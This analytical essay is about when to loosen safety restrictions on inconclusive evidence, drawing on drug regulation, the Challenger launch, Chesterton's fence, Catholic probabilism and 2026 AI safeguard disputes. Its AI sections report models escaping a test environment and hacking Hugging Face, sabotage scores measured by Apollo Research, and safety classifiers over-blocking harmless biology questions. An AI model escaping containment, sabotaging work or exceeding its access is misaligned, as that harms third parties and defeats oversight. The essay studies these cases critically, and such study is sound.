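# Revising a safety restriction when the evidence is inconclusive

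## The decision and its two possible errors

When the AI company Anthropic released its model Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it blocked almost every question about biology, because knowledge that helps a drug researcher can also help someone who wants to build a biological weapon. Two months later, according to Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026), the company allowed many everyday health and classroom questions but still blocked subjects such as virology and toxicology. Anthropic could test this narrower block but could not prove by testing that it was safe.

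Institutions of every kind have to decide whether to loosen safety restrictions. A *restriction* is a standing rule or safeguard that forbids, blocks or limits an activity to prevent harm. People often impose restrictions early, out of caution, and someone later asks to loosen them, usually before anyone can show that loosening is safe. The evidence at that point is *inconclusive*, meaning that it makes a conclusion more or less likely but leaves a reasonable person in doubt.

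*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem called the "evidence dilemma". Policymakers may write useless rules if they regulate a new technology before the evidence is in, or allow serious harm if they wait. Loosening an existing rule differs in that somebody once judged the danger real enough to act on, perhaps for reasons that nobody wrote down.

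### How a restriction loosens

Suppose a bridge has a ten-tonne weight limit. If the council raises the posted limit to fifteen tonnes, that is a *relaxation*, an open change that allows something the restriction used to stop. If the council leaves the sign alone but decides that "ten tonnes" means the lorry without its load, that is a *reinterpretation*, a new reading of an unchanged text that alters what the restriction stops. Both changes allow heavier traffic. A *waiver* lets one applicant do what the rule forbids, such as driving one crane across on one Sunday morning, and leaves the rule in force for everyone else. *Expiry* ends the restriction on a date or at an event that its makers fixed in advance, unless somebody renews it.

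These changes differ in who has to act and who is likely to notice. People who object to a relaxation can see it and fight it. A reinterpretation can go through in an internal memo, and its supporters can point to the text and say that nothing has changed. Waivers add little danger if they are rare, but a council that grants one to every haulier who asks has relaxed the limit without saying so. When a limit expires, heavy traffic starts on the appointed day unless someone makes the case for the limit again, even if no engineer has looked at the bridge in the meantime.

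### The AI terms

In AI, a restriction is often a piece of software or a condition of access. A *frontier model* is one that matches or exceeds the most capable AI systems of its day, and a *safeguard* is any measure that protects against harm from an AI system. A common safeguard is the *safety classifier*, a smaller AI system that checks requests to a model, or the model's answers, and blocks or reroutes those it classifies as risky. Anthropic runs classifiers on every request to Fable 5. A flagged request goes to a less capable model, and the user can see the switch.

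A classifier can err by firing on a harmless request (a *false positive*) or by missing a harmful one (a *false negative*). Some false positives are deliberate. The *safety margin* is the part of a restriction that stops probably harmless cases so that fewer harmful ones get through. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that in launch week even the question "What is protein?" set off Fable 5's filters.

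A *safety framework* is an AI developer's published policy stating which capabilities call for which safeguards. Bengio and colleagues count twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025, and most such efforts remain voluntary. *Staged access* means opening a model to limited groups first, or to different groups under different safeguards. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* describes one model with two names. Fable 5.1 is for general use, and Mythos 5.1 is for members of the company's trusted access programs, with safeguards that allow more work in cybersecurity and the life sciences. OpenAI's *Life Science Research Special Access Program* is closer to a waiver. The company reviews an institution's biosafety and security controls before granting a less restricted service, and concedes that its standard safeguards "can create high friction for some researchers".

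### Two errors, one of them hard to see

Whoever decides on a restriction can err by loosening one that is still needed (*wrongful relaxation*) or by keeping one that prevents little or no harm (*needless restriction*). With the same evidence, making one error less likely makes the other more likely. Reducing both requires better evidence or a more precise rule. Statisticians would call these type I and type II errors, but writers on drug regulation disagree about which is which. Most call the approval of a harmful drug a type I error, while Creators' *FDA Policies Kill* uses that label for the refusal of a good one.

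A classifier's mistake in a single case is a smaller matter than either error. One blocked question about caterpillars does not make a biology filter a needless restriction, since a safety margin exists to stop questions like that. The filter is needless if all its blocking together prevents little or no harm. (Part of it can be needless too, and most real disputes are about a part.)

Much of the writing on why one error is more visible than the other concerns the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides whether a new drug may go on sale. *Why the FDA Has an Incentive to Delay* explains the difference. If the FDA allows a harmful drug, the victims are identifiable and the public hears about them, so the error tends to be corrected. If it refuses a good drug, the people the drug would have saved don't know who they are, so nobody complains and the refusal stands.

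Pandolfi, in *The Invisible Graveyard*, quotes former FDA commissioner Alexander Schmidt as saying he could not find one case in which a congressional committee had investigated a failure to approve a drug, while hearings criticizing approvals were too many to count. Henry Miller, writing for the Hoover Institution, argues that this asymmetry leads officials to put their own interest above the public's. NCPA's *FDA Interest vs Public Interest*, a summary of his argument, calls wrongful refusals "usually nonevents".

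CEI's *Deadly Overcaution* tries to make the hidden loss visible by asking how many people died yesterday waiting for a newly approved drug that will start saving lives tomorrow. Pandolfi suggests that about 30,000 Americans may have died because US approval of beta blockers, a class of heart drugs, came three years after Britain's. That figure rests on an estimate of what would have happened with earlier approval, and nobody can identify which individuals, if any, died because of the delay.

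Most of these writers are campaigning against the FDA's caution, and Schmidt's remark is secondhand. Their account of who gets the blame is still convincing, and *Drug Evaluations*, a scholarly paper, also complains that American drug testing largely ignores the loss from refusing good drugs. The amount of blame is therefore a poor guide to the size of either loss, and anyone considering whether to relax a restriction has to look for the losses that nobody reports. This doesn't show that the FDA refuses too many drugs. If a bad approval does more damage than a bad refusal, an agency should lean toward refusal, whatever its officials' motives.

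The argument carries over to AI only in part. A user whose question trips a classifier knows about it if the system gives notice. NDTV Profit's *Claude Fable 5 AI Model Refuses To Explain Caterpillar Metamorphosis Into Butterfly* (2026) reports that in July 2026 users posted screenshots of Fable 5 blocking questions about mitochondria and open problems in cancer research. Anthropic first planned to silently degrade answers to requests that seemed aimed at developing a frontier model, and switched to an open downgrade only after an outcry, Understanding AI reports. Without notice, those users would have had worse answers and nothing definite to complain about. But even a screenshot shows only the blocked question, and a treatment that a researcher failed to find because of the block would be as invisible as the unapproved drug.

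Harm after a relaxation may also be harder to see in AI than in medicine. Bengio and colleagues note that companies have less reason to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or difficult to trace, and that many potential harms from AI fall on third parties. A developer, unlike the FDA, also sells the product it restricts. It soon loses customers if a restriction is needless, while the harm from wrongly relaxing one may fall on others much later, though a disaster publicly linked to the company would hurt it too. The visibility of the errors may therefore make a drug regulator too strict and an AI company too lax, so it helps to ask who bears the consequences of each error before assuming a bias in either direction.

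### Four ways evidence can be inconclusive

"The evidence is inconclusive" can describe four quite different situations, and they need different remedies.

The evidence may be inconclusive because there is too little of it. If 300 patients take a new drug, a side effect that affects one patient in 10,000 has only about a 3% chance of appearing even once. A trial of that size would therefore probably show no cases whether or not the drug has that side effect. More observation helps, but for rare harms it can take a very long time.

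The evidence may conflict. For example, one red team (a group that attacks a system to find its weak points) might get past a safeguard in an afternoon, while another reports after a month that the safeguard holds. Bengio and colleagues note that a red team's membership, instructions and tools can all change what it finds, so the sensible first step is to compare how the two teams worked. Averaging the two results would be a mistake, because if the successful attack is genuine, the safeguard has a hole no matter how many others failed to find it.

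Evidence can also be indirect, measuring something close to the question rather than the question itself. A model's score on written virology problems has some bearing on whether it could help a person grow a virus, but growing a virus also takes physical work and equipment. Eric Kauderer-Abrams, Anthropic's head of life sciences, told Reuters that in biology the final test is still real lab work (*Anthropic quietly sets up biology lab as it ramps AI drug program*, The Korea Times, 2026). He was talking about research, but the same holds for tests of danger. A test closer to the real task would give more direct evidence, but in this field it may itself be dangerous to run.

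Finally, the people who produced the evidence may have a stake in the answer. Anthropic decides how far it can safely loosen its biology filter. It also sees its biggest opportunity to benefit the world in the life sciences, has set up its own biology laboratory and bought the firm Coefficient Bio for about $400 million in stock, The Korea Times reports. A stake gives the tester a motive to choose convenient tests or publish the favorable ones, though it doesn't show that the tests are wrong. Outsiders often can't check, because developers have information they don't disclose.

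*Regulatory Error with Endogenous Agendas*, by Carpenter and Ting, presents a mathematical model in which a firm knows more about its product than the regulator does and can run experiments in public view before submitting the product for approval. When the experiments are short, the regulator is more likely to approve bad products from firms that can experiment cheaply, which tend to be large, and the good products it rejects come mostly from small firms. The pattern reverses when the experiments are long. A regulator in that position needs to know who ran the tests and how long they lasted, as well as the results.

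One study can have several of these defects at once. More data from the same interested party, on the same indirect measure, fixes the shortage of data but not the conflict of interest or the indirectness of the measure.

### Burden of proof and standard of proof

The *burden of proof* is the duty to supply the evidence, and the side that bears it loses by default if the evidence falls short. The *standard of proof* is how strong the evidence must be to meet that burden. People who argue about who has the burden often settle that question and then discover that they disagree about the standard.

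Suppose that a fair reading of the evidence makes it 70% likely that a relaxation would do no serious harm, and 30% likely that it would. Here is what happens under four combinations of burden and standard:

| Who bears the burden | What that side must show | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Those who want to relax | Safety is more likely than not | They succeed; the restriction loosens |
| Those who want to relax | Safety is at least 95% likely | They fail; the restriction stays |
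| Those who want to keep it | Serious harm is at least 10% likely | They succeed; the restriction stays |
| Those who want to keep it | Serious harm is more likely than not | They fail; the restriction loosens |

The evidence is the same in every row. Shifting the burden of proof does not settle the decision unless the standard of proof is also stated. The right percentage for that standard depends on how bad it would be to lift a needed restriction or to keep an unneeded one.

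People in such disputes often say, "There is no evidence of harm." If the defenders of the restriction bear the burden of proof and have no evidence to offer, they lose under any reasonable standard of proof. If the burden lies with those who want to relax the restriction, the claim helps them only to the extent that somebody looked for the harm in a way that would probably have found it. Bengio and colleagues warn that the absence of identified risks does not imply that those risks are low, since red teams frequently miss flaws, particularly when they have limited access or resources. A thorough search that finds nothing is some evidence of safety, and the standard of proof determines whether it is enough.

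According to Bengio and colleagues, several AI companies released new models with additional safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. In effect, the companies put the burden of proof on the case for safety and set a strict standard, close to ruling out the risk, so doubt alone was enough to justify restrictions. Whether to apply the same burden and standard when removing those safeguards is a separate choice that someone has to make openly.

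A decision to loosen a restriction therefore has several steps, taken in order. The first is to establish what the restriction was for and whether a proposed new reading would quietly change that purpose. The second is to choose a standard for departing from a rule when in doubt, drawing on theoretical proposals and the practice of courts and safety regulators. The third is to turn that standard into a threshold by weighing the harm each of the two errors would do. Only then is it worth asking whether the weak evidence reaches the threshold. If it does, the remaining questions are how small to make the change and how to make sure that someone can undo a mistake. For AI systems, company policies and AI laws add further conditions. The whole sequence can be tried on three AI restrictions that developers loosened in 2026.

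## What the restriction was for, and whether a new reading changes it

A council considering raising the ten-tonne limit on its bridge should first find out why an earlier council chose ten tonnes. There are four likely reasons, and each calls for different evidence.

The limit may be a response to a known harm, such as a beam cracked by a heavy lorry. In that case, the council needs to know whether the cause is still there. An engineer's report that the beam has since been replaced is direct evidence on that question. Ten years without a crack is much weaker evidence, because the limit itself may have prevented cracks.

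A restriction may be a provisional precaution, as when a council limits a bridge to ten tonnes because nobody knows how strong it is and an engineer has yet to inspect it. If the inspection never takes place, the passage of time is not evidence that the bridge can carry more. OpenAI took a similar precaution in February 2026 with its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026), the company treated the model as "High" in cybersecurity, a rating for models that could remove the bottlenecks to large-scale cyberattacks, without definitive evidence that it belonged there. The model had passed three tests that OpenAI considers necessary but not sufficient for the rating, so the company could not rule it out. A clear failure on a harder test would be a good reason to lift the extra safeguards, but a few months without an incident would not.

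A third possibility is that the engineers thought the bridge could carry fourteen tonnes, and the council posted ten because drivers misjudge their loads. The difference is a safety margin, and better data can shrink it. With a weighbridge at each end, a thirteen-tonne limit might be as safe as the old ten-tonne limit was. The same goes for classifiers. On a deliberately difficult set of user prompts, OpenAI's cybersecurity monitor caught 77.8% of the risky ones, but only 37.1% of the prompts it flagged were risky. OpenAI accepted the false alarms to catch more dangerous requests. A more accurate monitor could catch just as many and block fewer harmless ones.

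Finally, the villagers may simply not have wanted heavy lorries driving past the school. That is a moral or political decision, and surveying the beams can't settle it. A real example is the British rule against growing human embryos in the laboratory for more than 14 days. The Warnock Committee proposed it in 1984, choosing a point close to when the first trace of the body's axis appears. For decades nobody could keep an embryo alive that long. In 2016 two laboratories came close, and the rule began to stop research that scientists could do. That is a fair reason to reopen the debate, but it doesn't show that the limit was in the wrong place. Facts can also undermine a moral limit if it rests on a factual mistake. Otherwise the decision belongs to whoever has the authority to set such limits, which is usually not an engineer or a safety tester.

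Many restrictions exist for more than one of these reasons. If a council proves that the bridge can carry fifteen tonnes, it has addressed the engineers' concern but not the parents'. People who want a limit removed tend to argue against whichever reason is easiest to rebut, so it helps to list them all before the argument starts.

### Chesterton's fence

The best-known argument for asking why a restriction exists before removing it comes from the English writer G. K. Chesterton. In *The Thing* (1929), he imagined a fence across a road. One reformer sees no use for it and wants to clear it away. A more intelligent reformer tells him to go away and think. If he can come back and say what the fence is for, the second reformer may let him destroy it.

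Chesterton argues that somebody built the fence and presumably had a reason, so a person who sees no point in it has probably overlooked something. He still gives three discoveries that could justify removing it: its purposes were bad, they have since become bad, or the fence no longer serves them. For example, a licensing rule that established firms invented to keep out competitors had a bad purpose from the start. A weight limit no longer serves its purpose once the beam it was set for has been replaced.

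People nevertheless use the passage to argue for leaving things alone. The Society of G.K. Chesterton's *Lecture 57-The Thing* uses it against Catholics who want to reform the Church's liturgy or doctrine. Chesterton was defending the traditional family, and he added that people who do not see the use of it "had much better preserve it". He therefore treats not knowing the fence's purpose as a reason to keep it. That is a sensible default when a reformer can find out the purpose, since he will probably do the reading if he has to do it before getting his way.

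Chesterton's principle works badly where nobody can recover the reason for a rule. The official who wrote it may be dead and the files lost, or a committee may have settled on a round number without a reason for that exact figure. Chesterton thought that whoever put up the fence probably had a reason, but committees produce many rules that no member quite intended. If reformers always had to state the original purpose before changing anything, the institutions with the worst records would have the most permanent rules. The principle would then amount to "we have always done it this way", which assumes that the first decision was right and that nothing has changed since, the two things the inquiry was supposed to check.

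A more usable version requires an honest but limited search for the rule's original purpose. Someone reads the minutes, asks the people who were there, finds out what happened just before the rule appeared, and looks at how similar institutions manage without it. If the search finds nothing, the decision-makers list the harms that the rule could plausibly be preventing, judge the proposal against those, and record that they are guessing. Not knowing the reason still leaves doubt, which favors a smaller change over a larger one. AI developers have less excuse than most for skipping the search, because their restrictions are rarely more than a few years old and they can usually still contact the people who wrote them.

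### Reinterpretation and how to test it

Supporters of a reinterpretation can claim that nothing has changed, so they don't have to announce a change or prove that it is justified. Reinterpretation tempts honest people too, perhaps more than dishonest ones, because someone who would never break a rule can still persuade himself that it doesn't apply.

Some reinterpretations are perfectly legitimate. Nobody can draft a rule for every case, and sometimes the narrow reading really is what the drafters meant. Four questions help to tell the difference:

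1. Did anyone state this reading before the case that needed it? A council that explained its weighing method when it put up the sign deserves more trust than one that discovers the method on the day a favored haulier turns up with a heavy load.
2. Does the reading fit the purpose of the restriction? "Ten tonnes without the load" fails at once if the purpose is to protect the beams, since a beam carries the load as well as the lorry.
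3. Would the people who offer the reading accept it when it makes the rule stricter? Suppose the council decides that the limit refers to the weight in a lorry's papers, whatever it weighs on the day. An overloaded lorry with papers for nine tonnes may now cross. An empty one that weighs eight tonnes but has papers for eighteen may not. If the council waves both of them through, it is using two readings and choosing whichever is more convenient.
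4. Has the institution published the reading as a change? If people outside had understood the rule differently, then for them it is a change, whatever the drafters had in mind.

A bad answer to the first question is only a warning, because people often notice an unclear clause only when the first real case comes up. The second question matters most. A reading that defeats a restriction's purpose is a relaxation, and whoever proposes it should have to produce the evidence that an open relaxation would need. A bad answer to the fourth is the easiest to fix, since the institution only has to make an announcement.

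### The Challenger launch, 1986

On January 28, 1986, the space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch, and its crew of seven died. Hot gas had escaped through a joint in one of the two solid-fuel booster rockets. The boosters were built in segments, and two rubber O-rings were meant to seal each joint, the second as a backup. The Rogers Commission, which investigated the accident for the US president, concluded that the rings did not seal properly in the cold.

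The designers had not expected hot gas to damage the rings. After the second shuttle flight, in November 1981, engineers from Morton Thiokol, the company that built the boosters, found that gas had eaten into one of them. The sociologist Diane Vaughan describes what happened next in *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996). The engineers found a plausible cause and tested how much of a ring could burn away before it stopped sealing. A ring could lose more material than they had seen burned away on any flight, so they and their counterparts at NASA classed the damage as an acceptable risk. When later flights came back with worse damage, the engineers repeated these steps, and each time the group accepted a little more. Vaughan calls this the *normalization of deviance*, in which people come to regard as normal something that their own standards used to count as a fault.

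The requirement that the joints must seal stayed in place, but the working meaning of a good seal changed from "no gas reaches the rings" to "the rings don't burn through". The physicist Richard Feynman, a member of the commission, criticized that reading in an appendix to its report, writing that "Erosion was not something from which safety can be inferred." He argued that the damage was a sign that the engineers did not understand the joint, so they should not have calculated a safety margin from it.

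The reading also fits badly with the reason for having two rings. In 1982 NASA formally stopped counting on the second ring as a reliable backup, and a few months later it waived its requirement for a backup. In 1985, after the first ring in one joint had failed completely, Lawrence Mulloy, the NASA manager in charge of the boosters, formally barred further launches until engineers had solved the problem. He then waived the bar for every later flight, including Challenger's last.

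Vaughan argues that these people followed their procedures conscientiously and did not knowingly gamble with the crew. Parts of the record are hard to reconcile with that. In July 1985 a Thiokol engineer, Roger Boisjoly, warned his superiors in a memo of "a catastrophe of the highest order", so he certainly had not come to see the damage as normal. The Rogers Commission concluded that Thiokol's managers, under pressure the night before the launch, overrode their own engineers to accommodate a major customer. The two accounts are partly compatible, and Vaughan also gives production pressure a large part in NASA's culture. But her account explains the years of accepted damage better than it explains the decision that night.

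That night, with freezing weather forecast, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at 53°F or warmer, the lowest temperature at which a shuttle had flown. NASA's managers objected, and Mulloy asked whether Thiokol wanted him to wait until April. Thiokol's managers then asked for a break, conferred, and withdrew the recommendation.

Launch reviews normally required the contractor to show that its rocket was ready. Boisjoly told the commission that this time the engineers had to "prove beyond a shadow of a doubt that it was not safe". Robert Lund, the Thiokol vice president who gave way, testified that they had tried and failed to prove that the motor would not work. The burden of proof had moved to the people who wanted to wait, and the standard had risen to near certainty, without anyone announcing either change. The engineers could not have met that standard with flight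 data, because no shuttle had launched in such cold.

They had some relevant data but discussed only part of it. They compared only the flights with damaged rings. One of those had launched at 53°F and another at 75°F, so temperature seemed to make little difference. The commission later added the undamaged flights to the comparison. All four launches at 63°F or below had damaged rings, compared with three of the twenty at 66°F or above. Leaving out the undamaged flights had hidden this pattern.

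Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley (1989), in *Risk Analysis of the Space Shuttle*, calculated what the full record implied. They used 23 of the 24 earlier flights, since NASA had never recovered the boosters from the other one. Their method was logistic regression, which fits a curve for the probability of an event, here damage to the rings in one of the six joints of this type. If *p* is that probability and *t* is the temperature in degrees Fahrenheit, one of their fitted curves is

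log(*p* / (1 − *p*)) = 5.085 − 0.1156 *t*

At 31°F, the launch temperature, *p* is about 0.82, which means damage in about five of the six joints. At 60°F it is about 0.14, or less than one joint on average. Damage did not always lead to disaster, so Dalal and his colleagues combined these figures with estimates of how often gas would get past the first ring, damage the second, and then get past that too. They estimated the probability of catastrophic failure to be at least 13% at 31°F. Waiting for 60°F would have reduced it to about 2%.

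Challenger's launch was 22 degrees colder than any earlier one, and Michael Lavine argued in the same statistics journal in 1991 that the data could not support a firm estimate so far outside their range. Wade Robison, Boisjoly and two colleagues argued in 2002 that it is unfair to blame the engineers for not drawing the graph, because they did not have the temperatures of all the earlier flights that night. Neither argument strengthens the case for launching. If the 13% estimate is unreliable, the risk at 31°F was unknown, and under NASA's normal burden of proof an unknown risk of that kind was reason enough to wait.

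### GPT-5.3-Codex, 2026

OpenAI's safety framework, the Preparedness Framework, requires a set of safeguards for any model that reaches High in a dangerous field. GPT-5.3-Codex was the first model that OpenAI treated as High in cybersecurity. *AI safety experts say OpenAI’s rogue models may mean the company has* (Nolan, 2026) lists the required safeguards: tighter security, protection against misuse by outsiders, help for people who defend computer systems, and protection against the model itself behaving deceptively or unpredictably when the company uses it heavily for its own research. The dispute is about the last item, which guards against *misalignment*, where a model pursues aims its developers did not intend.

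OpenAI released the model on February 5, 2026, without treating those safeguards as mandatory. It wrote in the system card that it had "recently realized" that the framework's wording was ambiguous. The wording could give the impression that every model rated High in cybersecurity needed the safeguards for internal use, whatever else it could do. OpenAI said it had meant to require them only when high cyber capability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently over long periods. It promised to make this clearer in future versions.

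The Midas Project, a group that monitors AI companies, said that OpenAI had violated California's SB 53 by breaking its own rules. The law, in force since January 2026, requires large AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, though they may revise it openly. Fines can run into millions of dollars. *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) reports that OpenAI rejected the Midas Project's interpretation and said it was confident it had complied, but conceded that its own wording was ambiguous. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, had read the same documents and replied that "it doesn't look ambiguous to me". The state Attorney General's office would not confirm or deny an investigation.

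OpenAI published its reading in the same document that announced the model, so the timing looks bad. But no earlier model had reached High in cybersecurity, and a drafting error can easily go unnoticed in a clause that nobody has had to apply. A draft or internal memo from before the release that contained "in conjunction with" or a similar phrase would greatly strengthen the company's case. The Midas Project responds that, even if the wording was unclear, OpenAI should have clarified it before releasing the model.

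The new reading does better when judged by the restriction's purpose. OpenAI explains that hacking skill removes one obstacle for a model that might try to copy itself out of the company's systems or sabotage its research. To succeed, the model would also need to work for a long time without help. If it can't, the danger is smaller, and it could be reasonable to apply a rule aimed at that danger only once a model has both abilities.

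But then it matters a great deal whether the model has the second ability, long-range autonomy. OpenAI admitted in the system card that it lacked robust tests for this and relied on proxies such as TerminalBench, a benchmark of command-line tasks. A spokesperson told Nolan that the model had not shown long-range autonomy on these proxies and that internal experts agreed. The Midas Project pointed out that OpenAI's previous, weaker model already led global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

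Apollo Research, an outside firm that tested the model for OpenAI, gave it a mean score of 0.88 out of 1 for carrying out sabotage when instructed to, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2. The firm warned that gains like this may weaken safety arguments that depend mainly on a model being unable to do harm. OpenAI's reading depends on such an argument. However, Apollo used short tasks in a sealed test environment, so the results provide little evidence about autonomy over days.

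OpenAI also handled doubt about the two abilities differently. In cybersecurity, it applied the safeguards because it could not rule out that the model was High. It was also in doubt about autonomy, but there it treated the doubt as a reason not to apply them. *ChatGPT-5.3-Codex Is Also Good At Coding*, a review posted on the forum LessWrong, argues that the misalignment safeguards were due even on OpenAI's own reading, because a company that can't rule out high autonomy has to assume it. The review goes too far in claiming that OpenAI admitted it could not rule this out. OpenAI admitted only that it lacked robust tests. Still, the inconsistency is real, and I can find no explanation for it in the system card.

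Unlike NASA's managers, OpenAI published its reading, but it presented the note as a clarification of what it had always meant. It also had some protection, having monitored its own staff's use of such models for five months, and it took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low propensity for misalignment. But the monitoring only examined what a model had done afterwards. OpenAI conceded that this would not have been an adequate safeguard against the risks of internal deployment, so the choice of reading made a practical difference.

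In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its models, one of them unreleased, had escaped from an isolated test environment during a cybersecurity evaluation and broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. The models had reportedly worked on their own for days. Tyler Johnston, the founder of the Midas Project, told Nolan that OpenAI had said in February the safeguards could wait because its model lacked long-range autonomy. The model behind this attack clearly had it, he said, "so where are the safeguards now". These models were newer and more capable, so the incident doesn't prove that GPT-5.3-Codex had the same ability in February. But it makes the narrow reading much less useful to OpenAI, because models that combine hacking skill with days of independent work need the safeguards under either reading.

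Critics also asked whether the models had reached Critical, the level above High, at which OpenAI had promised to halt further development until it had specified adequate safeguards. Calvin and Johnston both thought they probably had. Johnston acknowledged that the wording was open to dispute, because the definition refers to previously unknown software flaws "of all severity levels" and the flaws in this attack may not have been severe enough. OpenAI did not answer Nolan's specific questions about the rating but promised a technical report. This was the second dispute over the framework's wording, and both arose after the events they concerned.

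OpenAI has since started to rewrite the framework. It said so in August 2026, in the same announcement that described pauses in training, as The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training* reports. Its models were approaching or crossing thresholds in a document written largely in 2023. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites the Hugging Face incident and early evidence that a coming model, Astra, might be Critical in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, puts the overhead of the company's new monitoring at about 20% of compute, which suggests how much money can depend on whether a safeguard applies.

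By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* listed alignment tests and close monitoring among its measures for internal deployment. Better rules for later models do not determine what the old wording required in February. No ruling on the Midas Project's complaint appears to have been published.

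## Proposed standards for departing from a rule in doubt

OpenAI treated its doubt about one of GPT-5.3-Codex's abilities as a reason to apply safeguards, and its doubt about another as a reason not to apply them. An institution can avoid that kind of inconsistency by choosing a general standard beforehand for how probable it must be that a rule no longer binds, or is no longer needed, before one may depart from it.

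Catholic theologians argued about this question from the sixteenth century to the twentieth. Priests used their work in confession, where they had to tell people whether a doubtful act was a sin. A law that certainly exists binds the people under it, and an act that certainly breaks no law is permitted. The theologians argued about acts that might or might not break a law.

When it was doubtful whether a law was binding, the theologians called the opinion that it was the *safe* opinion, since a person who obeys a law that turns out not to exist has done nothing wrong. The *less safe* opinion was that one is free to act. They used "probable" somewhat differently from how we use it now. J. M. Harty explains in Catholic Answers' *Probabilism* (2019) that an opinion was *solidly probable* if many prudent people could assent to it because of its arguments or the authority of those who held it.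 Two contradictory opinions could both be probable in this sense, much as two doctors can both have respectable diagnoses of the same patient.

### Five answers and a late supper

The strictest standard was *tutiorism*, from the Latin for "safer", under which a person must obey the law unless the case for freedom is close to certain. *Probabiliorism* required only that the case for freedom be more probable than the case for the law. Under *probabilism*, a solidly probable case for freedom was enough, even if the case for the law was certainly more probable.

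*Equiprobabilism* lies between those last two. The case for freedom only has to be as strong as the case for the law if the doubt is whether the law exists at all, but it has to be stronger if the doubt is whether an existing law has ceased.

*Compensationism* was a later attempt to reconcile the three middle positions. It requires a good reason for doing what may be forbidden, and a better one if the law is important or the case for freedom is weak. It sets no fixed level of probability.

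Popes condemned both the most lenient and the strictest positions. *Denzinger*, a collection of official Church teachings, includes a 1679 decree against *laxism*, the view that one always acts prudently in relying on a probability, "however slight". In 1690 the Church condemned the extreme form of tutiorism, which did not let people follow even the most probable opinion in favor of freedom.

The old rule against eating meat on Fridays shows how the five doctrines differ. Suppose a traveler reaches an inn around midnight, the innkeeper offers him beef, and the two clocks in the room disagree. On a Thursday night he needs to know whether the ban has begun, and on a Friday night whether it has ended. All the schools require him to make a reasonable effort to find out before relying on any of the doctrines, so say he has asked everyone in the inn and is still in doubt. The percentages below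 are a modern simplification, and the 30% case assumes that the clock in his favor is a good one.

| Doctrine | Thursday, 50% likely that the ban has not begun | Friday, 30% likely that the ban has ended | Friday, 50% likely that the ban has ended | Friday, 70% likely that the ban has ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tutiorism | No beef | No beef | No beef | No beef |
| Probabiliorism | No beef | No beef | No beef | Beef |
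| Equiprobabilism | Beef | No beef | No beef | Beef |
| Probabilism | Beef | Beef | Beef | Beef |
| Compensationism | Beef if he is hungry | Beef if he is very hungry | Beef if he is hungry | Beef if he is a little hungry |

Even a probabilist may not act on two contradictory opinions in the same case. Catholic Answers gives the example of a priest who eats meat because Friday is probably over, and puts off his Friday night prayers because Friday probably isn't over. He may not do both, since he would certainly be breaking one rule or the other.

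### Is "more likely than not" a natural place to stop?

Probabiliorism tells a person in doubt to follow the opinion with the better case. Its defenders argued that he should choose whichever opinion is more likely to keep him from sin. The probabilists replied that if the aim is to avoid the danger of sin, a 30% chance of sinning is still a danger, and he can avoid it only by obeying the law until the case for freedom is practically certain. This stricter standard is tutiorism, which the probabiliorists themselves rejected.

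I think the probabilists were right about this. A threshold of 50% makes sense only if the two possible mistakes are equally bad.

The probabilists also argued that ordinary people can't tell which of two respectable opinions is slightly more probable, so a standard that depends on the difference is useless to them. The probabilists' opponents answered that experts had usually done the comparison already, and that a person must follow the law only if the case for it is notably stronger.

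But relying on experts caused trouble for probabilism too. Probabilists usually held that an opinion could become solidly probable if five or six learned and prudent theologians reached it independently, provided no authority had overruled it and no argument had refuted it. Critics said that one could find five or six serious authors in favor of almost anything. An institution that wants to loosen a restriction is also tempted to look for experts who agree, and it can pay them. Five supporting reports are much weaker evidence if the institution commissioned ten in total.

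### The possession argument

Equiprobabilism treats the two kinds of doubt differently because of the maxim "In a doubt the possessor is to be favored." Connell's *Reflex Principles* traces the maxim to disputes over ownership. If two people claim a field and their evidence is equally good, the one who already possesses it keeps it.

St. Alphonsus Liguori, the doctrine's chief defender, adopted it in about 1762. Its supporters applied the maxim to law and liberty. People are free before a law exists, so liberty is "in possession" and they remain free if the arguments for and against the law's existence are equally strong. Once a law certainly exists, it is in possession and still binds when there is equal doubt about whether it has ceased. Connell explains in *Equiprobabilism* that doubts about existence include whether a law extends to the case at hand. Doubts about cessation include whether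 someone has already fulfilled a duty or been exempted from it. If one side has a notably stronger case, that side wins regardless of possession.

The probabilists replied that liberty is always in possession, because a law can only bind someone who was free to begin with. Schussler (2005) describes this as placing the burden of proof on the moral law rather than on the person. The reply isn't very convincing, because a previous owner of the field also had it first, and that doesn't make him its possessor today. If the law certainly took away some of a person's freedom, he needs a reason to think he has it back.

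The possession argument also has a weakness. Possession settles a dispute over a field because somebody has to farm it in the meantime, and because nobody would be secure if an equally good claim were enough to evict them. But possession is hardly evidence of who owns the field. Similarly, a restriction's existence can break a tie, but it adds little to the evidence that the restriction is needed.

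The wording of the question can also change the answer, even when the bridge and the evidence are the same. Suppose the council's weight limit lapses every year unless renewed, and the engineers are evenly divided about whether the bridge needs it. If the council asks whether there should be a limit next year, liberty is in possession and the limit lapses. If it asks whether the need for the existing limit has ceased, the law is in possession and the limit stays.

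The Catholic Church has a similar asymmetry. Under the Vatican's *Code of Canon Law*, a law does not bind when there is doubt about the law, but when in doubt, one may not presume that an earlier law has been revoked. If the doubt is about a fact, the law still binds, but the competent authority can grant an exemption (Mwandha, 2016, *Sources of the Norm About Doubt of Law and Lack of Obligation*). Most doubts about safety restrictions are doubts about facts, such as whether a beam is sound. On this model, the restriction would stay in force, but the competent authority could grant a waiver.

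### Do these doctrines apply to institutions?

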